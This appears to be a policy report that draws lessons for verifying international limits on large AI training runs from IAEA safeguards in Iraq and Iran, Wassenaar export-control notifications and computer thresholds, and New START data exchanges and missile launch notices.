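Iraq's undetected programme led to a full review of safeguards. According to an IAEA history, the aim was to monitor all of a state's nuclear and nuclear-related activities rather than only the plants it had declared. The reform programme, called 93+2, had two parts. The Washington Institute describes one part as measures the agency already had the authority to take but had not used. The other needed new legal powers, and in 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model text for these, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). Each state decides whether to accept it.

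| | Comprehensive agreement | What the Additional Protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Research without nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment |
| Access | Agreed points in declared plants, with special inspections elsewhere | Any place on a nuclear site, and other declared locations if the agency has a question about them |
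| Notice | Usually 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site where inspectors are already working |
| Environmental samples | Places where inspectors already have access | Any location the agency names |

The protocol's wider declarations cover activities that a secret programme needs before it has any nuclear material. Iraq built and tested its separation equipment without breaking any accounting rule that an inspector could have checked. Under the protocol, a state must declare the workshops that make such equipment, and omitting one is itself a violation. An AI agreement could similarly cover large chip purchases and grid connections as well as the clusters themselves.

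Environmental sampling is simple and hard to defeat. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes. Enrichment and reprocessing nearly always release some particles, which can stay in cracks and dust for years. Training runs leave nothing comparable in a building, so the evidence would be in logs, which are easier to delete than particles are to remove.

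The protocol still limits inspectors' access. The agency may not check a state's declarations mechanically, and the state can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. If a state says it cannot give access to an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency another way, such as by offering access to an adjacent location. A state can therefore still refuse access, although the protocol makes refusing more awkward.

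### Iran from 2002 to 2025

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The International Atomic Energy Agency's accounts contained nothing about Natanz, and Iran was not yet required to declare it. Iran's safeguards agreement then required design information only 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material, so Iran could legally spend years building one without telling the agency.

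Inspectors investigated, and Iran gave the agency a dossier on its past work. In a report in late 2003, the agency described Iran as having consistently misled others about the scope of its programme, according to the business magazine MEED. Iran agreed to the Additional Protocol at about the same time but has never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, and again for some years until February 2021.

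That month Iran also stopped following the newer rule on design information, under which a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that Iran is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply this rule. Iran has announced plans for several new reactors but has given the agency no early design information on them.

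A separate dispute concerns traces of uranium that inspectors detected at older sites Iran had never declared. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran insists that its programme has always been peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, citing its many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities.

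The agency's statute then required the Board to report Iran to the Security Council. The Board put this off in June, September and November 2025, according to a UK government statement (2026), at first in the hope that Iran would change course. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, diplomats told AFP (2026). Russia and China voted against. Both can veto any Council decision, so Al-Monitor (2026) considers concrete action unlikely.

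Counting from 2019, the Board took more than seven years to reach a step with Iran that took nine months with North Korea. A large AI training run lasts about three months, so even if a suspicion reached an AI agreement's governing board in nine months, the model would usually already be on sale.

### Using intelligence from member states

In all three countries, inspectors learned of sites from sources outside the agency. Satellite images from governments led them to the Iraqi barracks and the North Korean waste sites, and Iranian exiles exposed Natanz. An inspectorate that refused such help would miss a great deal, because it has no spies and could not buy detailed satellite images until the late 1990s.

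Governments choose what information to pass on, and when. They tend to report their rivals and not their friends. They also remove details that could expose a source, which makes the information harder to judge. Some of the information is also wrong. The UN commission that was disarming Iraq alongside the IAEA once named a site in Salah al-Din province where Iraq might have hidden an underground reactor for making plutonium. Inspectors examined the site and its surroundings in detail and found no underground facility, according to a UN document on the IAEA's tenth inspection. The opposition group that revealed Natanz later announced two more enrichment sites, but no independent source had confirmed them when Bellona, an environmental organisation, wrote about them.

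The worst case came in 2003. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the IAEA, describes in his memoir *The Age of Deception* how the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the Security Council with intercepted telephone calls and satellite photographs as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. IAEA inspectors in Iraq were checking such claims, and they concluded that documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. ElBaradei told the Council so on 7 March, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later. The agency had tested the intelligence correctly but could not make a government accept the result.

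The agency uses outside information mainly to decide where to look and what to ask. When North Korea complained about this, Blix's team answered that the agency's own samples had already cast doubt on the country's initial report, so it could not ignore information about two sites that might explain the discrepancy. The team asked North Korea for an explanation, visited what it could, and requested samples from the places that still looked suspicious. The Board based its finding of non-compliance on the mismatched samples and the refusal of access, so the finding would have held up even if the pictures had been misleading.

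An AI secretariat should also treat a tip as enough to trigger a question or a visit, but not a finding. Many of its tips about Chinese clusters would come from the United States, and China would object much as North Korea did.

Commercial satellites have made the agency less dependent on governments. In February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency had seen the traffic in commercially available images, which did not show what the vehicles were carrying.

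### Attacks on declared sites

On the day in June 2025 when the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day and the inspection never took place, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

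By the agency's assessment, the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Its inspectors stopped work when the bombing started, for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement, as the IAEA (2025) reported, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them from the country. Then the dispute became political:

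- On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.
- On 9 September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections.
- On 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.
- On 2 February 2026 Iran wrote that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".
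- On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, including the sites of some nuclear facilities, and the agency stopped its remaining inspections.

Iran has also accused the agency of helping its attackers. In June 2025 its foreign ministry called the agency's reporting biased and said it had served as a pretext for the war. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, rejected this and pointed out that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iran made a newer argument in a November 2026 statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It wrote that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that there was no solid guarantee it would not use this information for further attacks.

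There is no public evidence that confidential safeguards data was used to target the bombing. Natanz had been publicly known since 2002, and the large plants are visible in satellite images. But Iran is right that information shared with the Board is hard to keep secret. Reuters saw the agency's confidential November report on the day it was issued to member states. Such reports have included the size and enrichment of Iran's uranium stock, and the Board has also asked for the stock's locations.

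The agency formally answers that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States added that no technical or safety reason now prevents inspectors from returning to the bombed sites. Neither point really addresses Iran's fear, because two of the governments that want to know where the uranium is, one of which sits on the Board, have already bombed the sites where they thought it was.

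Access briefly seemed likely to improve. In June 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the attacks had not damaged. Later that month Grossi said an interim deal between Washington and Tehran gave the agency access to the other sites, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans for this, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). By late November the agency had not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025, and its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. In its latest report it asked Iran for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

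The agency therefore has to rely on old figures. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. This stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The traditional goal is to detect the diversion of such material within a month, but the agency has been unable to check the stock for well over a year. It also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is, though diplomats believe it is in the tunnels there. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% stock before the bombing, so the attacks that destroyed Iran's machines also left the agency knowing less about its uranium.

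Like Iran, Iraq lost a declared site to an attack when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, although the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Iraq's large secret enrichment effort came afterwards. IAEA member states later passed resolutions declaring that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, but the agency cannot enforce this. Hiding a site does not guarantee its safety either, since Israel destroyed an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007. Still, a government that expects an attack has good reason to fear that declaring a site will reveal to the enemy what is inside it, how far work has progressed and when staff will be there.

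The same worry would arise over AI if governments came to see a rival's training run as a serious military threat. The location of a large data centre is rarely secret, so declaring it reveals little. It is more dangerous to declare that a decisive run is under way in a particular building and will finish in March. Under a cautious agreement, governments could report a run's size and developer without naming the building, or name the building only to a secretariat that kept it confidential.

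Governments could also promise not to attack the sites they declare to each other. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in 1988, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the nuclear installations it covers. Each tells its enemy where its sites are because the agreement does not protect unlisted sites.

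## How Wassenaar members tell each other about exports

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement report arms and dual-use exports to each other partly so that a buyer refused by one government cannot quietly get the same goods from another. The Arrangement is not a treaty. Its 42 governments exchange confidential notices and meet in Vienna, where they have a small secretariat, but there are no inspectors and nobody checks whether the notices are true. Governments could set up a similar exchange for AI much faster than they could build another IAEA, so it matters how well this one works.

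### CoCom's veto and what replaced it

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Members kept common lists of strategic goods, and any member could veto another's sale of the most sensitive ones to the bloc. This East-West focus made little sense after the Cold War ended. CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994.

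Russia, formerly CoCom's main target, joined the negotiations for the new arrangement in September 1995, and 33 states approved its founding text, the Initial Elements, in July 1996. The members now include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) reproduce the Initial Elements as members had amended them by July 2014. Members agree to control everything on a munitions list and a list of dual-use goods and technologies. The Dual-Use List has two annexes, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, for items that matter more to military power. According to a footnote, Russia and Ukraine regard the control list only as a reference for selecting goods.

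Each government applies the lists through its own law. The *UK export control list 2025* (2025), for example, puts a code beside each entry that comes from Wassenaar, with separate codes for sensitive and very sensitive items. Members promise "extreme vigilance" for very sensitive items, but each decides what that means. A US government page, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, explains that the US responded by excluding these items from most of the exceptions that let companies export without an individual licence.

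Wassenaar members cannot block each other's exports, as CoCom members could. The decision to approve or refuse a sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. But members take all collective decisions by consensus, including changes to the lists and the admission of new members, so any member can veto them, and this veto has turned out to be a considerable power.

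### What members report, and when

The formal reports cover exports to countries outside the group. If one member sells tanks or supercomputers to another, neither has to tell the rest. The main duties in the 2014 text are these:

| Event | What the other members learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of major weapons | Quantity, recipient state and, except for missiles, the model and type | Every six months |
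| Refused licence, ordinary dual-use item | Totals by item and destination country, with the reason | Twice a year |
| Refused licence, sensitive or very sensitive item | The individual case, including the buyer, any agents, the stated use and the reason | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 |
| Approved licence or transfer, sensitive or very sensitive item | Totals by item and destination country | Twice a year |
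| Undercut, sensitive or very sensitive item | That a member has approved a sale another refused | Preferably within 30 days of approval, at most 60 |

The weapons reports use eight categories, from battle tanks and warships to rifles. Members took most of the categories from a UN register of arms transfers and have widened them several times, for instance by lowering the minimum size of a reportable warship from 750 to 150 tonnes in 2002. The reports describe past deliveries, so they help governments notice a build-up of arms but give no warning of a particular shipment.

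For dual-use goods, the important message is the denial notification, in which a government tells the other members that it has refused an export licence. This warns them about the buyer. A company refused a sensitive machine for a missile factory may try again through a supplier in another country, describing its business more innocently. An official who has seen the earlier refusal can recognise the name or address.

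Wassenaar allows a member to approve an export essentially the same as one another member has refused, which is called undercutting. If the item is sensitive and the refusal came within the previous three years, the approving government must tell all the other members. The notice is meant to make undercutting embarrassing and to give the government that refused a chance to ask for an explanation.

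Members also exchange more general information, which is closer to what governments might want to know about AI. The founding text suggests topics such as "projects of concern" in non-member countries, including a project's level of technology, present status, future plans and the technology it still lacks. It also suggests sharing information about the companies and routes that a country uses to acquire goods. All of this is voluntary and concerns non-members. Wassenaar members have never agreed to describe their own most advanced projects to each other, as an agreement on training runs would require.

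### A refused computer

Suppose that on 1 March Norway refuses to license the export of a powerful computer on the Sensitive List to a research institute in a non-member country. Norwegian officials suspect the institute designs missiles. The institute then finds a supplier in Portugal, and Portugal approves the sale on 1 June.

| Date | Event | What the other members learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Norway refuses the licence | Nothing yet |
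| By 31 March, or 30 April at the latest | Norway sends a denial notification | The type and number of computers, the buyer and its agents with their addresses, the stated use, the reason for refusing |
| 1 June | Portugal approves the sale | Nothing yet |
| By 1 July, or 31 July at the latest | Portugal sends an undercut notice | That Portugal has approved a sale Norway refused |
| Next half-yearly report | Portugal reports its approved licences | The item, number of units and destination country |

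Portugal broke no rule. Its officials had Norway's notice when they decided and could have called Oslo, but nothing required them to. Norway may not hear of the approval until 60 days later, when the computer could already be running in the institute. If Portugal had approved the sale in mid-April, it might not have known about Norway's refusal.

Members share much less if the computer is only on the ordinary Dual-Use List. Norway would then include the refusal in a half-yearly total that does not have to name the institute. Portugal would not have to report its approval, so Norway might never find out about the sale.

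These deadlines would be too long for training runs. If a government refused to allow a 90-day run and the company rented a cluster abroad instead, the first government might not hear of the other country's approval until the run was two-thirds finished.

### Consulting before an undercut

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate association of countries that export nuclear materials and equipment, has a stronger rule. Its members agree to consult the government that refused an export before they approve an essentially identical one. Under this rule, Portugal in the example would have to consult Norway in May, before the computer left Portugal.

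Consultation gives Norway earlier notice and Portugal better information. The reason in a denial notification can be a single vague line, because all 41 other Wassenaar members receive it, including Russia. In a private conversation, Norway might say which missile programme it suspects and how it knows. Portugal might answer that the institute has since moved to a different building and let inspectors in. The rule requires Portugal only to hear Norway's concerns, so Portugal can still approve the sale.

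The consultation rule slows down licensing and makes the government that asks reveal a pending deal to a country whose own companies may want the business. A government might also refuse a sale for commercial or political reasons and then use consultations to pressure others. Suppliers of nuclear equipment handle relatively few sales and agree fairly well on what they want to prevent, so they can accept these drawbacks more easily than exporters of computers and machine tools.

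Wassenaar's members discussed a "denial consultation mechanism" at their 2002 plenary, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. In 2014 the founding text still required a member only to give notice after licensing an export essentially identical to one that another member had refused. The EU's dual-use regulation goes further, requiring a national authority to consult the member state that refused before licensing such an export.

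For AI, consulting first would be worth the extra trouble, at least for the largest training runs. Few companies can pay for them and few sites can host them, so officials would have only a handful of cases a year to discuss.

### How the lists measured computers

The Wassenaar entry for computers is the closest precedent for a compute threshold. Members had to agree on a measure of processing power, set a threshold above which controls applied, and keep changing it as the technology improved.

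CoCom and then Wassenaar used a measure called composite theoretical performance for more than a decade, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second. In December 2005 Wassenaar members agreed to replace it with adjusted peak performance, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure adds up the peak speed of a computer's processors, after multiplying each by a weight:

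adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (trillions of weighted operations per second), and the threshold started at 0.75.

An Nvidia H100 does about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second on its ordinary circuits, so it counts as about 10 weighted teraFLOPS, or about 31 if an official classes it as a vector processor. Either way, a single chip's rating is more than ten times the limit that once applied to a whole computer.

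The measure suits weather models and simulations of nuclear explosions, which need very precise numbers, but it fits AI badly. Developers train models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, and the formula leaves out the H100's 16-bit rate, which is about 30 times its 64-bit rate. A manufacturer could take a chip far below the threshold by removing nearly all its 64-bit circuits, without making it any worse for training. The rules also exclude combinations of processors that communicate only over a local network, so officials do not add up the performance of all the processors in a data centre. An AI threshold based on a similarly narrow definition would encourage companies to design around it.

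Members raised the threshold in 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015. It had reached 29 weighted teraFLOPS, nearly 40 times its starting value, before they changed the computer entry again in December 2021. Each change took effect only when governments put it into national law. The table shows how long that took in the United States.

| Members agreed | US rule followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 (new measure) | April 2006 | 4 months |
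| December 2009 | June 2011 | 18 months |
| December 2011 | July 2012 | 7 months |
| December 2013 | August 2014 | 8 months |
| December 2015 | September 2016 | 9 months |
| December 2021 | Early 2023 | About 14 months |

Part of the delay comes from American law, which requires the president to report to Congress before the limit goes up. President Obama sent the report for the 2011 increase in March 2012, three and a half months before the new rule (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012). The delay after 2021 was long partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US agency that writes these rules, first implemented controls on four other technologies from the same Wassenaar meeting, in August 2022.

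Raising the threshold every two years was tolerable for computers, but the largest training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, they would become about 25 times larger between updates. If the threshold stayed the same, a register meant for a few exceptional runs would soon fill up with routine ones.

Governments have reason to be careful about copying the increases for AI, though. Wassenaar members consider whether buyers can get an item from countries outside the group, and a control on computers loses its purpose once machines of that speed are widely available. A training run of 10^26 FLOP does not become harmless because more companies can afford one, and with better algorithms it produces a more capable model than it did two years earlier. Raising an AI threshold might keep the paperwork manageable, but governments would lose information about models at least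 as powerful as those that once worried them.

### Russia's objections and the parallel lists

Changes to Wassenaar's control lists need Russia's consent, which has been much harder to get since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. During 2022 and 2023, members proposed controls on several new technologies, but Russia objected and the group accepted only minor and editorial changes. Some governments then acted alone. Spain restricted exports of quantum computers with more than 34 qubits and low error rates, and the Netherlands restricted exports of equipment for making advanced chips. The United States already required licences for many AI chips. Britain and Canada introduced similar national controls in 2024.

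The EU had a particular difficulty, because its common list normally copies what the international regimes have agreed. In May 2024 EU trade ministers said they would look for a way to adopt controls "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). The existing regulation offered a way, because the European Commission (2025) reads its power to amend the list as covering commitments that EU states have made as Wassenaar members, even if Wassenaar has not yet added the items to its own list.

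In May 2025 the EU states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments of this kind, according to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025). The resulting controls took effect that November. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that the new items have their own "500" series of codes, to separate them from items the regimes have agreed. The new items include quantum computers, chip-making equipment and some advanced computing chips. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) reports that Britain adopted similar entries a month later.

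The parallel list has kept growing. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the Commission announced further additions in September 2026, including advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units. The additions took effect on 20 November. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) lists the chips under entry 3A501, a 500-series code, so they seem to be among the items the full Wassenaar membership has not agreed on.

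Wassenaar members still update their control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports new or clarified entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. These updates are useful, but the statement mentions neither AI chips nor quantum computers.

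The parallel lists restore the controls but not the exchange of information. Wassenaar requires members to report refusals only for items on its own Dual-Use List. If Spain refuses to export a chip that is only on the 500 series, it does not have to tell Japan or the United States through Wassenaar. It could do so voluntarily, since the founding text welcomes extra notifications. But confidential information sent to the whole membership also goes to Russia, so Spain would probably prefer to tell its allies directly.

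Wassenaar's founding text has rules for admitting a state but none for expelling one. An AI agreement that set its thresholds by consensus would also risk deadlock if relations between two members broke down. Members could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on a formula that adjusts the threshold each year, or by letting a large majority change technical definitions. They would also need to decide whether a member that blocked every proposal could keep receiving the others' reports.

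### Secrecy and common practice

Outsiders have almost no way to judge how well members report. The founding text treats all notices as "privileged diplomatic communications", and the same confidentiality covers members' discussion and use of them. The chair publishes a short statement after each annual meeting. In the two-page statement for 2025, the chair reported that members continued to exchange information on transfers, but not how many notices they sent, how many governments sent them or how often one member undercut another.

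The rules make uneven reporting almost certain. A government has to report a refusal only if it considers its reasons relevant to Wassenaar's purposes, and the lists of what a notice should contain are only "indicative". If a government discourages a company from applying, there is no refusal to report. Differences in national law also make reporting uneven. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Kolja Brockmann points out that states differ in how strictly they interpret some key terms in the control lists. One country might therefore refuse a licence for software and report the refusal, while another requires no licence for the same software.

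An AI agreement could avoid some of this fairly easily. If the secretariat published every year the number of declarations from each member, outsiders could see who was taking part without learning anything about a particular run.

The exchange is arguably still useful without a full set of notices, because its stated aim is to develop "common understandings of the risks" of certain exports. At their meeting in December 1996, members compared their export policies towards Sudan, Central Africa and the former Yugoslavia, and announced that none of them supplied arms to the sides fighting in Afghanistan. They have since agreed on guidelines for controlling portable anti-aircraft missiles, arms brokers and electronic transfers of technology. Members' licensing and enforcement officials hold their own regular meeting, and the group briefs non-members on changes to the lists.

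These habits have had effects beyond the formal exchange. Brockmann says Wassenaar provides de facto international standards for controls on military goods. Even the EU's parallel controls began as commitments that EU members accepted within Wassenaar, so the shared technical work seems to have survived the political deadlock. It is hard to say how many dangerous exports this has prevented, since governments might have refused them anyway.

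AI officials have similar groundwork to do. Governments do not yet count operations in the same way, and they have not agreed whether a training run includes experiments and post-training as well as the main computation. Regular meetings could settle such questions before governments exchanged any sensitive figures, so that their later declarations would be comparable.

### Models, algorithms and training data

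The Wassenaar lists contain no general entry for AI models. Brockmann examines how far the existing entries might still cover them, along with the algorithms and data used to train them. The lists can cover all three as software or as technology.

The controls cover software that an entry describes specifically, and software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using another item on the lists. A model trained to guide a particular missile would probably meet the second test, but a general model that can write code, summarise contracts and help a missile engineer probably would not.

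Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as blueprints, formulae or technical data. Brockmann therefore thinks it could conceivably include algorithms, training data and finished models. But the controls apply only to information "required" to reach the performance that made the product sensitive. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely qualify. Training data is more likely to qualify if someone has selected and labelled it for a military purpose. A collection of labelled radar images of warships, for example, has a much clearer intended use than a copy of the public web.

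Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are generally exempt from controls, which narrows the coverage further. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download therefore usually takes the model outside the lists, however capable it is. Governments can still use "catch-all" controls on unlisted items destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. These controls depend on the exporter or the government knowing what the buyer intends.

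Enforcement is difficult even when the law is clear. A company can send a model abroad over the internet, with no physical shipment for customs to inspect, so authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers may also not realise that they are exporters.

Brockmann suggests that governments publish clearer guidance and say which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. Wassenaar or the EU could also add control-list entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. These proposals are sensible for military and surveillance systems but would do little for general-purpose models. Brockmann warns that controlling all widely useful data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

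Even with better definitions, Wassenaar would have a large gap as a register of training runs, because export controls apply when something crosses a border. An American company that trains a model in the United States and keeps the weights there has exported nothing, so it needs no licence and the US government has no approval or refusal to report. The same is true of a Chinese company in China. Governments could use Wassenaar's forms and deadlines for AI, but the training run itself, rather than an export, would have to trigger the duty to report.

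## Data exchanges and launch notices between Washington and Moscow

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, required each government to notify the other whenever a missile left its factory. The notices went directly between the governments rather than through an international secretariat, and each side checked them with its own satellites and inspectors. The treaty expired in February 2026, but most of the exchange had stopped three years earlier. A separate 1988 agreement on missile launches has outlasted the treaty.

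### The database

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total ("The World and Japan" Database, *New START*, 2010). To check these limits, each government needed to know what the other had and where it was, so the treaty created a database of the numbers, types, locations and technical features of both sides' missiles, launchers and bombers.

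Each side sent its first full set of data within 45 days and a complete update every six months. Between updates it sent notifications. The US government's article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*, explains the main deadlines:

| Event | When the other side had to be told |
|---|---|
| A solid-fuel missile leaves its factory | At least 48 hours before |
| A missile moves to another site, or other data change | Within 5 days |
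| A side destroys or converts a weapon | 30 days before starting, then within 5 days of starting and of finishing |
| A prototype becomes a new type of missile | After its 20th test flight, or 30 days before deployment |
| Inspectors arrive in the country | At least 32 hours before |
| Half-yearly update of the whole database | Within 30 days of the end of the period |

The five-day rule did not apply to warheads, so changes in their number appeared only in the half-yearly update.

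The messages used standard forms. A U.S. Department of Defense template for a prototype missile has fields for its type, length, diameter, identifier, location and the date of the change. Duty officers could process such a message at night without having to interpret diplomatic language. The U.S. State Department counted more than 25,000 notifications exchanged between the two countries by early 2023, an average of between five and six a day.

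Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. The original START treaty of 1991 used these only for missiles on mobile launchers. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines an identifier as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number" that the owner applies with its own technology. Identifiers make it harder for a country to keep extra missiles and show inspectors the same permitted ones at several bases, because finding one missile whose number is missing from the database is enough to expose a false declaration.

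Even this simple idea took years to work out in practice. In November 2013 the treaty's joint commission was still discussing how to copy a submarine-based missile's identifier onto its launch tube so that inspectors could access it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013).

The treaty's secrecy rules were almost the reverse of the IAEA's. Each government gave its main adversary the coordinates of its missile bases, but neither could publish the other's coordinates, identifiers or site diagrams unless both agreed. The public got only totals, such as the September 2022 counts of 1,549 deployed warheads for Russia and 1,420 for the United States.

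### One missile from factory to inspection

Suppose Russia builds a Yars, a solid-fuel missile carried on a truck, at its Votkinsk factory and plans to send it to a base on 10 May. By 8 May it has to give Washington the missile's type and identifier and the factory's coordinates. The 48 hours' notice lets the United States watch by satellite as the missile leaves.

The missile may spend up to 30 days in transit. It arrives on 14 May, and Russia reports the new location by 19 May. On 1 June a crew loads it onto a launcher, and Russia reports this by 6 June. The missile now counts towards the limit of 700. In September, Russia's next full update lists it at the base and gives new warhead figures.

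If the United States decides to inspect a Russian missile base, it announces that a team will land in Russia but does not say which base it wants to see. The team leader normally names the base within four hours of landing, which leaves little time to rearrange anything. At the base, the Russians state how many warheads each missile carries, and the inspectors choose one missile to check. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how staff open the missile's front end under a soft cover, so the inspectors can count the warheads without seeing their design. If Russia declared four warheads for that missile and the inspectors count five, the declaration was false.

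Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. The U.S. Department of Defense lists ten at missile, submarine and bomber bases and eight at other sites, such as storage sites, test ranges and bases that a side said it had closed. If a country has 300 missiles and has put extra warheads on 30 of them, checking ten at random each year has about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and about a 96% chance over three years. If it has cheated on only one missile, the chance is about 3% a year.

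Random checks are good enough for arms limits, since one extra warhead makes no military difference. They would be much less reassuring for AI, where a single undeclared training run might matter a great deal. However, there would be so few declared runs of the largest size that inspectors could check every one.

Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons in ways that would impede verification. A side that cut up a bomber had to leave the pieces in the open for 60 days. Governments could make similar promises about data centres, such as not building roofs over the cooling equipment to hide its size.

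### Notices of missile launches

The 1988 agreement began as part of the START negotiations. Both sides had drafted similar rules on announcing launches, and in May 1988 the United States suggested signing them separately. They did so on 31 May, three years before START was ready. The launch notices therefore did not depend on START or, later, on New START.

Each side must announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours in advance. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a submarine, the launch area can be as broad as a quarter of an ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position. Each notice is valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a new one.

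The notices go through two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department in Washington and one in the Russian defence ministry. US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed such centres in 1982, and the two governments agreed in 1987 to set them up. The centres also carried New START's notifications. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff contacted each other every two hours to test the line and sometimes sent messages that no treaty required.

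One of these unscheduled messages followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, when US forces went on high alert. According to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, the centre told its Russian counterpart that the alert was due to a national emergency and not directed at Russia. In November 2024 Russia used the channel to warn the United States about 30 minutes before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine, although the 1988 agreement does not cover missiles of that range. Officials use the channel every day, which makes it more likely to work in a crisis.

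A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after informing Russia, but the message never reached the radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Washington and Moscow later planned a joint centre where their officers would share early-warning data. Disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust kept it from opening, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026).

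### How a notice about a training run would differ

A government could announce a large training run in much the same format as a launch notice, giving the planned start date, the developer, the approximate size and the expected end. The existing forms and the centres' working habits would be easy to copy, but the incentives are less similar.

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a large missile within a minute or two of launch. If Russia tests one without announcing it, the United States finds out almost at once, so enforcing the agreement doesn't require inspectors. A training run gives no such signal. If a government doesn't announce one, others may find out only when the developer releases the model, and perhaps not even then.

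A country that announces a missile test protects itself, because the other side might otherwise mistake the test for an attack and fire back. The announcement reveals little, since the other side will see the launch anyway. An AI developer gets no such protection from announcing a training run, and the announcement could help its competitors. It might even alarm a rival that already fears the model will give its owner a decisive military advantage.

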